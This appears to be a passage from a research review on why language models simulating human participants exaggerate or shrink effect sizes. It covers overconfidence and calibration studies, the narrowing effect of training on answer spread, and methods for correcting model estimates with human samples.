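Moore and Healy (2008), in *The trouble with overconfidence*, distinguish three kinds of overconfidence. Overestimation means thinking you did better than you did. For example, a model might expect to come within half a point of the average human rating in 18 of 20 scenarios and manage only 11. Overplacement means ranking yourself too high relative to others, as when a model claims to judge speakers better than most people do but judges them worse. Overprecision means being too certain of your beliefs, as when only 60% of a model's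 90% confidence intervals contain the human average.

The three forms of overconfidence do not always occur together. On difficult tasks, people tend to overestimate their own performance but think they did worse than others. On easy tasks, they tend to underestimate their performance but think they did better than others. Overprecision is the most persistent form and the only one with an obvious link to effect size, because it concerns how many possibilities a judgement takes into account.

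### Unsure but far apart

Confidence calibration is how closely a model's stated or implied confidence matches how often it is right. Magnitude calibration is how closely its effect sizes match human ones. Suppose a model gives the precise Jamie a 6 and the vague Jamie a 3, and says there is a 40% chance that each rating is close to the human average. If such ratings are close 40% of the time, the model's confidence is well calibrated. But if people rate the two replies only one point apart, the model's effect is three times the human one. Another model could match the one-point difference while claiming to be 99% sure of ratings that are close only half the time.

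Training can also change a model's confidence without changing how much it exaggerates. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) describes training that led a model to express low confidence in most of its errors without making its reasoning less accurate. The same training might lower the model's stated confidence about Jamie but leave the three-point gap unchanged.

### Settling on one reason

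The best argument for a link, raised earlier, is that settling on a single explanation too quickly can make an effect too large. Suppose Jamie says "about $500" for one of three equally likely reasons: Jamie is incompetent, is in a hurry, or thinks a round figure will do. Incompetence would lower the rating by 3 points, and the other two reasons would not lower it. A careful listener averages over the three and takes off 1 point, while a model that settles on incompetence takes off 3.

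However, for overconfidence to change the average drop, the model has to settle on the same reason every time. If it picked one at random on each run, a third of its ratings would fall by 3 points and the rest would stay the same, so the average drop would again be 1. Overconfidence also doesn't determine which reason the model picks, so the next table assumes that it always picks the most likely one.

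| Incompetent | In a hurry | Round figure will do | Careful listener's drop | Committed model's drop | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 25% | 1.5 | 3 | 2 |
| 40% | 30% | 30% | 1.2 | 3 | 2.5 |
| 30% | 40% | 30% | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

If this argument is right, a model would exaggerate the effect when the damaging reason is the most likely one, and show no effect when a harmless reason is. With three possible reasons, the most likely has at least a one-in-three chance, so the model's effect could be at most three times the human effect. A few of Gemini 2.5 Pro's effects were more than 4.5 times the human size. That would require at least five possible reasons, or some that count in Jamie's favour and so shrink the human effect.

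Interactions offer a better test. In the earlier Rational Speech Act example, the chance that Jamie didn't know the price was 69% with the insurance agent and 31% with the friend. A model that always chose the likelier possibility would conclude that Jamie didn't know in the first case and did in the second. Precision would then add 3 points with the agent and nothing with the friend. The main effect would be 1.5 points, close to the careful listener's 1.4, but the interaction would be 3 points instead of 1.2.

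Claude Sonnet 4 showed nearly the opposite pattern, with main effects well above human size and interactions fairly close to it. The argument could still explain this. If the damaging reason is the most likely one in both settings, a model that commits to it exaggerates the main effect and shows no interaction, so a mix of such scenarios and the other kind could produce Claude's results. But an argument that fits such different patterns is hard to refute unless someone first establishes which reason is most likely in each scenario. Solt and colleagues asked their participants about the speaker's reasons, so the data for a first attempt may already exist.

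Two findings give the argument some support. Prompting models not to assume a single motive reduced exaggeration in Claude and Gemini, although the prompt also asked for a "balanced" evaluation, which may have caused the reduction. *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (2026) examined situations where either of two causes could have produced an effect. Learning that one cause was present should make the other less likely, which researchers call explaining away. For example, if you learn that Jamie was in a hurry, you have less reason to suspect incompetence. Most models made this adjustment more strongly than people did, and many made it more strongly still when they wrote out their reasoning.

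That would fit the larger effects found for reasoning models in Lerman and Dover's trust scenarios. But explaining away is correct reasoning, and people often do too little of it, so a model that draws a sharper conclusion than people do may not be overconfident.

The trust scenarios are also the biggest problem for the argument. Their descriptions left little to infer, yet all five models exaggerated effects, typically about twofold, so settling too early on an explanation cannot account for much of the exaggeration.

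Overconfidence could also explain attenuation. If GPT-4o mini took "shave" for a misprint of "shame" in the reworded moral scenario and settled on that reading, that would explain why its rating hardly changed. But if overconfidence can cause both exaggeration and attenuation, we can't use it to predict either one until we know how the model read the sentence.

Researchers could test this by asking a model how likely each reason is and how it would rate Jamie if that reason were true, then comparing the average of those ratings, weighted by likelihood, with its ordinary rating. If the weighted average dropped by 1 point and the ordinary rating by 3, the model would be failing to account for its own uncertainty. If both dropped by 3, the exaggeration would come from its beliefs about Jamie or from how harshly it rates incompetence.

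### How sure models are of their answers

Many models are overconfident in the sense psychologists use the word. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) found that all five models they tested overestimated the probability that their answers to reasoning problems were right. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* (2025), people and four models predicted higher scores than they got on tasks such as trivia, but only the people appeared able to adjust their estimates afterwards.

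In *LLMs are Overconfident*, Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) measured overprecision by asking models for rough estimates, such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania, with a range that should contain the right answer 99% of the time. The ranges contained it about 65% of the time. GPT-4o mini's ranges contained it 63% of the time when the target was 90%, and 64% when the target was 99%. Yet this was the model whose main effects in Mühlenbernd's study were close to human size or smaller.

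Epstein and colleagues suggest that the ranges are narrow because a model answers each query as if using only a random slice of the possibilities it has inferred, which leaves out the extremes. This theory predicts little exaggeration in Jamie's case. Suppose the slice covers 65% of the possibilities and there is a one-in-three chance that Jamie deserves a 3-point drop. Over many runs, the average drop would be about 0.73 points instead of 1, because the less likely possibility often falls outside the slice. With a two-in-three chance, the average would be about 2.27 points instead of 2, an exaggeration of only 13%.

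Results from 2026 vary more by model. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and scored the probabilities they stated. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Guessing among four options and always stating 25% would score about 0.19. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as the one human tester (0.105). Five models did worse than guessing, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worst, at 0.367. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of question.

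*Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) reports that most models tested in June were overconfident, while the leading models tested in July were nearly calibrated. Llama 4 Maverick was the most overconfident, with an average stated confidence of 87.5% and an accuracy of 58.3%. In the Straattaal study, the same model attenuated three of the five human effects and exaggerated only one. So a model can be very overconfident on one task and still understate most human effects on another.

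GPT-5.6 Sol's confidence was within 0.1 points of its accuracy on the portraits, but a related model, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra, was much too confident on mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had that model pick open conjectures that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling. For the 87 that were clearly stated and still open, it put its chances at 61.7% on average but solved only nine (10.3%).

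The model tended to give higher chances to the problems it went on to solve, and the differences between its stated chances were about the right size, unlike the familiar pattern of right direction and wrong size. From the problems with stated chances in the fifties to those in the eighties, the average stated chance rose by 30 points and the success rate by 33, though the higher group had only eight problems. The main problem was that every stated chance was too high, which would be a level error in a rating task.

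*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) found that models from six labs were right far less often than their stated confidence implied. They stated a confidence of at least 80 out of 100 for 72% of their wrong answers. That percentage alone doesn't prove overconfidence, because a model that is always 90% sure and right 90% of the time would state at least 80 for all of its wrong answers.

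Don Moore is now comparing overconfidence in people and models directly in two studies. *Overconfidence in people and LLMs* (Moore, 2026) elicits a whole distribution of belief and counts it as overprecise if it is narrower than the true distribution. In the second study, listed on the Social Science Prediction Platform as *Overconfidence in people and Large Language Models*, people and models guessed other people's survey answers and then estimated their own and others' performance. This study covers all three kinds of overconfidence, and forecasts for it closed on 30 November 2026. The platform shows no results for either study.

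Moore's measure of overprecision overlaps with compressed spread, the fault that produced Pew's nearly universal answers. Too narrow a spread inflates Cohen's d but not the Effect Size Ratio, so this kind of overprecision can explain part of the exaggeration in standardised effects but none in raw effects.

### What training does to the spread

Developers start with a base model, which simply continues text. They then train it on example answers, a stage called instruction tuning, and usually on people's preferences between answers. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) shows how preference training can narrow the range of answers. If people disagree about which of two answers is better, the mathematically ideal result of the training gives each answer a probability proportional to:

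starting probability × (share of people who prefer it)^(1/β)

The setting β controls how far the model may move from its starting point, and the paper describes results in which the share of people who prefer an answer is raised to the 10th or even the 100th power. If two answers start out equally likely and 60% of people prefer one of them, the 10th power gives that answer a probability of 98%. The paper connects this with a 2023 finding that models trained on preferences tend to be highly confident whether or not they are accurate.

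More recent evidence from one model suggests that much of the narrowing happens during instruction tuning, before preference training. Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, had successive versions of Llama 3.1 70B answer World Values Survey questions as people from 12 countries. The base model's answers had 1.22 times the human standard deviation. Instruction tuning cut this to 0.59, and preference training raised it slightly, to 0.64. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) adds that whether fine-tuning narrows or widens answers depends on the model and the data.

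Models that exaggerate more also do not consistently lose more of the human spread in answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which exaggerated most in Mühlenbernd's study, kept 87% of that spread in Ziaei's, more than any other model with such training. Claude Opus 4 kept 60%. Some of Gemini's spread may have been error, because it matched individual answers less often than most of the other models did.

*Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that training affects the size of differences. They compared three base models with their trained versions on 59 economic questions from a Pew survey. Each model answered in its own words as a member of one of six groups, such as Republicans or Protestants, and another model sorted the replies into the survey's categories. The table shows the average difference between groups, divided by the human difference.

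| Model | Base version | Trained version |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.69 | 2.24 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.66 | 2.01 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.70 | 2.06 |

All three base models attenuated the differences, and all three trained versions roughly doubled them. The measure ignores direction, so some of the doubled differences may be reversed. The trained versions were also less accurate about which groups differ most. *SimBench* (2025) found a related split, with base models more accurate on questions where people disagree and instruction-tuned models more accurate where they agree. We would expect this split if training pulls a model towards a single typical answer.

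But when Grief-Albert and colleagues asked for the percentage of a group that would choose each answer, the trained versions of the models were generally more accurate than the base versions. At least part of the exaggeration therefore seems to arise when a model plays a member of the group, rather than from overconfidence about what the group thinks. The study did not report whether the group differences are still doubled in those percentages, which would be useful to know. No published study seems to have made the same comparison for ratings of speakers like Jamie.

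### Overstated science

The closest parallel in written text is a summary that turns a finding about one sample into a claim about everyone. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. They counted a conclusion as broad if it dropped a quantity such as "75% of patients", changed the past tense to the present, or turned a result into a recommendation.

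Of 100 medical abstracts, 20% contained a broad conclusion, compared with 65% of ChatGPT-4o's summaries, 89% of Llama 3.3 70B's and 31% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. For full articles, the odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in summaries by human experts. Telling the models to avoid inaccuracies made broad conclusions more common, raising ChatGPT-4o's rate to 80%.

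Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that people who rate answers during training may prefer confident, widely applicable ones, but they did not test this. Their study measures how often summaries broaden a claim, not effect sizes. Model families also rank differently on the two measures. Claude models broadened claims least, but with precise numbers Claude Sonnet 4 exaggerated effect sizes more than GPT-4o mini did. Neither of those two models was in Peters and Chin-Yee's study.

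A later study used ratings, so it is easier to compare with the evidence on Jamie. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) showed 18 research conclusions to 432 people, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1. Some conclusions were generics, which are unqualified general statements such as "statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events". Others used the past tense or a hedge such as "might". The table shows how ratings of the generics differed from laypeople's ratings, in points on a 1-to-5 scale.

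| | How widely it applies | Credibility |
|---|---|---|
| Psychologists | −0.32 | −0.22 |
| Biomedical researchers | −0.48 | −0.24 |
| ChatGPT-5 | +0.25 | +1.05 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +0.53 | +0.69 |

Both models were less sceptical than laypeople, who were less sceptical than the experts. When asked how best to report a significant finding, ChatGPT-5 chose the generic wording in 52% of runs and often praised it as "confident". Of the people who made a choice, 6% picked it, and many criticised it as "overconfident". DeepSeek chose it in 4% of runs, even though it rated generics as applying more widely than ChatGPT-5 did.

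These errors are in the overall level of the ratings, but the models also differed from people in how much the wording affected their ratings. Judging from the published coefficients, moving from a generic to the past tense lowered laypeople's ratings of how widely a finding applies by roughly a quarter of a point. ChatGPT-5's change was 0.20 points higher than laypeople's and DeepSeek's was 0.28 points higher, so the tense made almost no difference to either model's ratings. These same two models rated the claims far more credible than people did.

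## Correcting the size of a model's effects

Mühlenbernd's motives prompt brought Claude's and Gemini's effects closer to human size, but only comparison with the human experiment could show this. A researcher cannot tell from the model's answers alone whether a new prompt has corrected an effect or made it worse. Other remedies depend less on the prompt's wording. The researcher can use only the order of the model's effects, shrink them all by a factor learned from earlier studies, train the model on human answers, or combine its answers with a small human sample.

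### Using only the ranking

A model that doubles every effect still ranks the best of ten messages first. Some researchers therefore propose using models only to pick the most promising interventions. Hullman and colleagues object that these rankings are less precise than they look. A list from 1 to 10 implies that the message in third place beats the one in fourth, but the model's errors may be larger than the gap between them. Hullman and colleagues cite a set of simulated situations, such as bargaining over a mug, in which a model got the sign of 10 out of 12 effects right. The two it got wrong were among the smaller effects, and many social scientists study small effects.

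The correlation between model and human effects gives a rough idea of how coarse a ranking is. If the two sets of effects follow a joint normal distribution with correlation r, the chance that the model puts two randomly chosen effects in the right order is:

½ + arcsin(r) ÷ π

With GPT-4's correlation of 0.81 in the survey experiments, the chance that it orders two messages correctly is 80%. That chance depends heavily on how far apart the two predictions are. It is 84% if they differ by a full standard deviation of the model's effects, but only 54% if they differ by a tenth of that. So the model can separate strong messages from weak ones but can't reliably order similar ones. GPT-4's correlations were lower in the megastudies, so its rankings there would be coarser.

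Even the treatment a model ranks first can be the wrong choice. Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions*, had GPT-4o predict the results of a Swedish trial of five ways to encourage COVID-19 vaccination. It ranked a treatment about social impact first, with a predicted increase of 5.7 percentage points, and a payment of 200 kronor second, with 4.2. Among real participants, the payment raised vaccination by 4.7 points and the social impact treatment by 0.1. GPT-4o's prediction for the payment was off by only 0.5 points, but anyone who followed its ranking would have chosen the social impact treatment instead.

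Hullman and colleagues suggest that labs could find out how coarse the rankings are by publishing how they used models to choose designs, along with the results from human participants. Labs would also have to test a few ideas that the model ranked low, to find out whether any of them deserved a higher rank.

### Shrinking every effect

A researcher can shrink a model's effects by fitting the slope described earlier to past studies and multiplying each new effect by it. Multiplying by a slope of about 0.5 greatly reduced GPT-4's errors in the survey experiments.

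No single factor can correct a model that exaggerates some effects and attenuates others. Suppose two human effects are each 1 point, and the model's Effect Size Ratios (ESRs) for them are 2 and 0.5. The last column shows the Calibration Deviation Score (CDS), where 0 is perfect.

| | Effect A | Effect B | CDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.0 | 1.0 | |
| Model | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Model × 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
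| Model × 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Model × 2 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 |

Multiplying both effects by the same factor leaves effect A four times as large as effect B, although the two should be equal. Halving both gives the best CDS but leaves effect B at a quarter of its human size. A researcher who looked only at the CDS would think the correction had worked.

Separate factors would help if researchers knew in advance which effects a model exaggerates. GPT-4o mini exaggerated effects on trust ratings, but it attenuated most effects in the reworded moral scenarios and, on average, the effects of the Upworthy headlines. Multiplying the headline effects by GPT-4's slope would roughly halve effects that were already too small. Spotify warns that a company relying on attenuated results would underestimate the value of its new features. A researcher needs human results for very similar effects to choose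 the right factor, and needs new results whenever the model changes.

Another version of this method uses people from the study itself. Hullman and colleagues describe fitting a line to human and model answers for the same people:

human answer = α + β × model answer

The researcher then applies the line to model answers for which no human answer exists. When the researcher calculates an effect, α cancels out, so the corrected effect is β times the model's effect. But this works only if the same line holds in both conditions. Suppose that within each condition, people whose predicted rating of Jamie is one point higher give a rating one point higher. Then β is 1, and the correction leaves an exaggerated effect unchanged. Spotify's researchers call a closely related requirement "surrogacy": given the model's prediction and a person's baseline characteristics, the version that person saw should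 give no further information about their answer. A model that exaggerates an effect in this way fails the requirement, so the researcher has to estimate the model's error separately in each condition and subtract it.

### Training on human answers

For *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained open-weight models on people's answers. The dataset contains 2.9 million responses from 400,491 participants in 210 experiments on nationally representative US samples. Each model receives a participant's demographic profile, the experimental condition and the question, and learns to give that person's answer. The researchers trained the models on 170 of the experiments and tested them on the other 40.

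The researchers measured the average distance the model's answers would have to move along a scale of length 1 to reproduce the distribution of human answers. They calculated individual accuracy as 100% minus the average error, expressed as a percentage of the scale's length.

| | Distance from human distribution | Individual accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B, before training | 0.205 | 72.9% |
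| Qwen2.5 14B, after training | 0.151 | 69.5% |
| GPT-4o | 0.174 | 72.9% |
| Random guessing | 0.203 | 61.2% |
| Resampled human answers | 0.125 | |

Training reduced the distance between the model's distribution and the human one by 26%, leaving it 13% smaller than GPT-4o's. (The conference abstract gives 36% and 15%, which don't match the scores in the results table.) The untrained model had done no better than random guessing on this measure, so it had much room to improve. Individual accuracy fell, as it often does when a model reproduces more of the variation among people. A Llama model trained the same way had a standard deviation of 0.195, close to the human 0.192, while GPT-4o's was 0.154. If its spread is also close to the human one within conditions, training should reduce the part of an inflated Cohen's d that comes from too little spread.

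Kolluri and colleagues cite models' exaggerated effects as a reason for their work, but they report no measure of effect size, so it is unclear whether training also corrected the raw effects. Training can bring a model's distributions closer to people's and still make its effect less accurate. Suppose people rate the precise Jamie 5.6 and the vague Jamie 4.9. An untrained model gives 5.1 and 4.4, with the same spread as people. Both averages are half a point too low, but the difference between them is 0.7, the same as for people. After training, the model gives 5.8 and 4.7. Each distribution is now only 0.2 points from the human one, but the effect has grown to 1.1.

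In each condition, the model's average can differ from the human average by at most the distance between the two distributions, so the error in the effect is at most the sum of the distances in the two conditions. If the distance is 0.151 in each, the error is at most 0.302 of the scale, or 1.8 points on a scale from 1 to 7. That limit is too loose to tell us much about an effect of 0.7 points.

In another test, Kolluri and colleagues trained a model on some of a study's conditions and had it predict the answers in the others. The distance between predicted and actual answers fell by 71%, and they suggest that models may learn how changing a condition affects answers. But most experimental effects are small compared with the variation among people, so a model that repeated the answers from the conditions it was trained on would also match the new ones closely, while predicting no effect.

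Batistoni and colleagues trained four open-weight models on related vaccination experiments and surveys, then had them predict the results of the Swedish trial. The predicted effects of the payment were 45, 20, 8 and −5 points, compared with 4.7 among the human participants. Some of the error came from the training data, which included only two cash incentives with observed behaviour. A labelling error made one of them appear to reduce vaccination.

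They also trained the same models on a pilot sample of 20% of the trial's participants. The predicted vaccination rates were within sampling error of the real ones in more than 80% of cases, but the models had reproduced the pilot's noise along with its averages. In the pilot, the payment group's vaccination rate was only 1.6 points higher than the control group's, and the models predicted an effect of 1.6 to 2.8 points. Across the five Swedish treatments, their typical error was 2.3 to 3.0 points, compared with 2.3 points for predicting that no treatment had any effect.

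Choosing prompts by how well the answers match people's can also make a model's effects less accurate. Li and Ji used GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku to simulate an experiment that tested 11 climate messages on 59,508 people in 62 countries. The prompt that best matched the answers of people who had seen no message included examples of similar people's answers. It increased the error in the messages' effects in 8 of 9 combinations of model and outcome. For Claude's predictions of people's actions, the average error rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points. A prompt that had the model reason from a psychological theory reduced the error in 8 of 9 combinations, but a researcher selecting for realistic answers would not reliably have chosen it.

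### Adding a small human sample

The most dependable correction uses human answers from the same experiment. Suppose that 200 people rate Jamie, with half of them reading each version. The researcher has a model answer as each of those 200 people, and also as 5,000 others from the same population. The combined estimate is:

D = M_large + (H_shared − M_shared)

M_large is the model's effect in the large sample. H_shared and M_shared are the human effect and the model's effect in the shared sample of 200. If people show an effect of 0.7 points, and the model shows 1.6 for the same people and 1.7 for the large sample, then:

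D = 1.7 + (0.7 − 1.6) = 0.8

The formula comes from correcting each condition separately. The researcher takes the model's average in the large sample and adds the average gap between human and model answers in the shared sample. Subtracting one corrected average from the other gives D.

The model's effect is more than twice the human effect, but the exaggeration cancels out of D on average. Suppose that over many repetitions of the study, the model's effect would average m and the human effect h. Then M_large and M_shared both average m and H_shared averages h, so D averages m + h − m, which is h, however wrong m is. Any single study can still miss the true effect by chance.

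Rearranging the sum makes the model's role clearer:

0.7 + (1.7 − 1.6) = 0.8

The estimate starts from the human result. The model's effect was 0.1 points smaller among the 200 people than in the large sample, which suggests that these 200 happened to react a little less than usual, so the estimate goes up by 0.1 points.

The guarantee holds only if the people in the shared sample and the profiles in the large one come from the same population. If the 5,000 profiles described older people, for whom the model shows an effect of 2.2, the estimate for the original population would be 1.3 instead of 0.8. The researcher must also assign the versions at random and use the same model and prompt for both samples.

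The model also must not have been trained on the human answers used to correct its estimate. If it had memorised the 200 answers, its answers for those people would show the same effect of 0.7 that theirs do. The correction would then be zero, and the estimate would stay at 1.7, with none of the exaggeration removed.

Van Loon and Kanopka (2026), in *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, derive a family of estimators of this kind. Several of them multiply the model's contribution by a weight, λ:

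D = H_shared + λ × (M_large − M_shared)

With λ = 0.5, the estimate for Jamie would be 0.75. With λ = 0, the researcher ignores the model. Without the weight, an uninformative model would add its own random variation to the estimate. The software chooses the λ that gives the most precise result, and it can use a different weight in each condition if the model predicts one better than the other.

### Why the saving is small

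The combined estimate saves money only if the model can predict how individuals differ within a condition. The people who read "about $500" may by chance include several harsh raters. If the model predicts that these people are harsh, its effect in the shared sample will be off in the same direction as the human effect, and the subtraction will remove some of the chance error. If the model predicts the typical answer for everyone in a condition, the subtraction will remove none of it.

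Broska, Howes and van Loon (2025), in *The Mixed Subjects Design*, express the gain as an effective sample size, the number of people who would give the same precision without a model. For a simple average with the best λ, it is:

effective n = n ÷ (1 − ρ² × N ÷ (n + N))

Here n is the number of people, N is the number of extra model answers, and ρ is the correlation between people's answers and the model's predictions of those answers. The table shows how many people would be needed, without model answers, to match the precision of 100 people plus an unlimited number of model answers.

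| Correlation with individual answers | Effective sample size |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 101 |
| 0.3 | 110 |
| 0.5 | 133 |
| 0.7 | 196 |

GPT-4's correlation of 0.81 in the survey experiments compares effects across studies, so it can't be used here. Correlations across individuals are usually much lower. Broska and colleagues added 100,000 model predictions to 10,000 human decisions about moral dilemmas, and Hullman and colleagues report that this raised the effective sample size to at most 11,275. The formula implies a correlation of about 0.35. At that correlation, even an infinite number of predictions would have raised the effective sample size to only about 11,400.

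Software examples can look more promising. In *Introduction to Mixed-Subjects Designs with the mixedsubjects Package*, van Loon and Kanopka use invented data to show how to spend $5,000 when a human answer costs $5 and a prediction costs one cent. The predictions correlate with the human answers at roughly 0.64 in one condition and 0.77 in the other. The best mix is 970 people and 7,500 simulated respondents, which is as precise as using about 1,900 people alone. With a correlation of 0.35, the same mix would be only as precise as about 1,090 people, when $5,000 would pay for answers from 1,000 people without a model.

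A language model may not be necessary. In the Swedish vaccination trial, the best gain was 15%, and an ordinary regression on four questions about vaccine attitudes came within 3 percentage points of it for every treatment. The gain also depends on how researchers collect the predictions. When Batistoni and colleagues replaced each predicted probability with a yes or no drawn at random with that probability, the average gain for the models trained on the pilot fell from 10% to 2%.

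Lowe, Sales and Gagnon-Bartsch (2026), in *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials*, use a model's predictions to adjust for differences among real participants instead of simulating people. When they asked GPT-4o mini directly which of 1,003 defendants would reoffend, it predicted that none would, so its answers couldn't be used to tell the defendants apart. They then had it compare defendants in pairs and counted how often it picked each one as more likely to reoffend, which gave more informative scores. Their largest gain, equivalent to almost 50% more data, came from a trial on citations in which the model was given the papers' abstracts, which is much more information than models get about most simulated participants.

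None of this helps someone who wants to know the size of an effect before collecting human data. Hullman and colleagues also ask whether researchers with enough human answers to estimate the model's error reliably would be just as happy using those answers alone. They probably would be for a cheap online survey. The added complexity makes more sense when each participant is expensive, as in a health trial, and a pilot has shown that the model can predict individual answers.

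### What a study should report

A study that compares model and human effects should report the average and standard deviation for both the model and people in every condition. Readers can then calculate the raw effects, the ESR and Cohen's d, and see whether a large d comes from a large difference between averages or a small standard deviation. The human effects also need confidence intervals. If researchers have corrected the model's effects, they should also report the original figures, the correction factor and the studies used to derive it.

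A report should include effects that people do not show, but count them separately. In *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (2026), GPT-4o's results matched the human ones in 91 of 108 tests (84%) of whether a treatment's effect differed between kinds of people. In all 91, neither GPT-4o nor people showed a significant difference, so always predicting "no difference" would have matched at least as many. Including that prediction as a baseline would make this obvious.

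The report should also state the exact version of the model, the dates of the queries, the temperature, the reasoning setting and the number of runs. It should include the full prompt with its layout, because layout made a large difference to GPT-5.2's choices in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Researchers who tried several prompts should make the results of all of them available. If they publish only the prompt that came closest to the human effect, they have fitted the prompt to that effect, and they need a new experiment to find out whether the prompt works for other effects.
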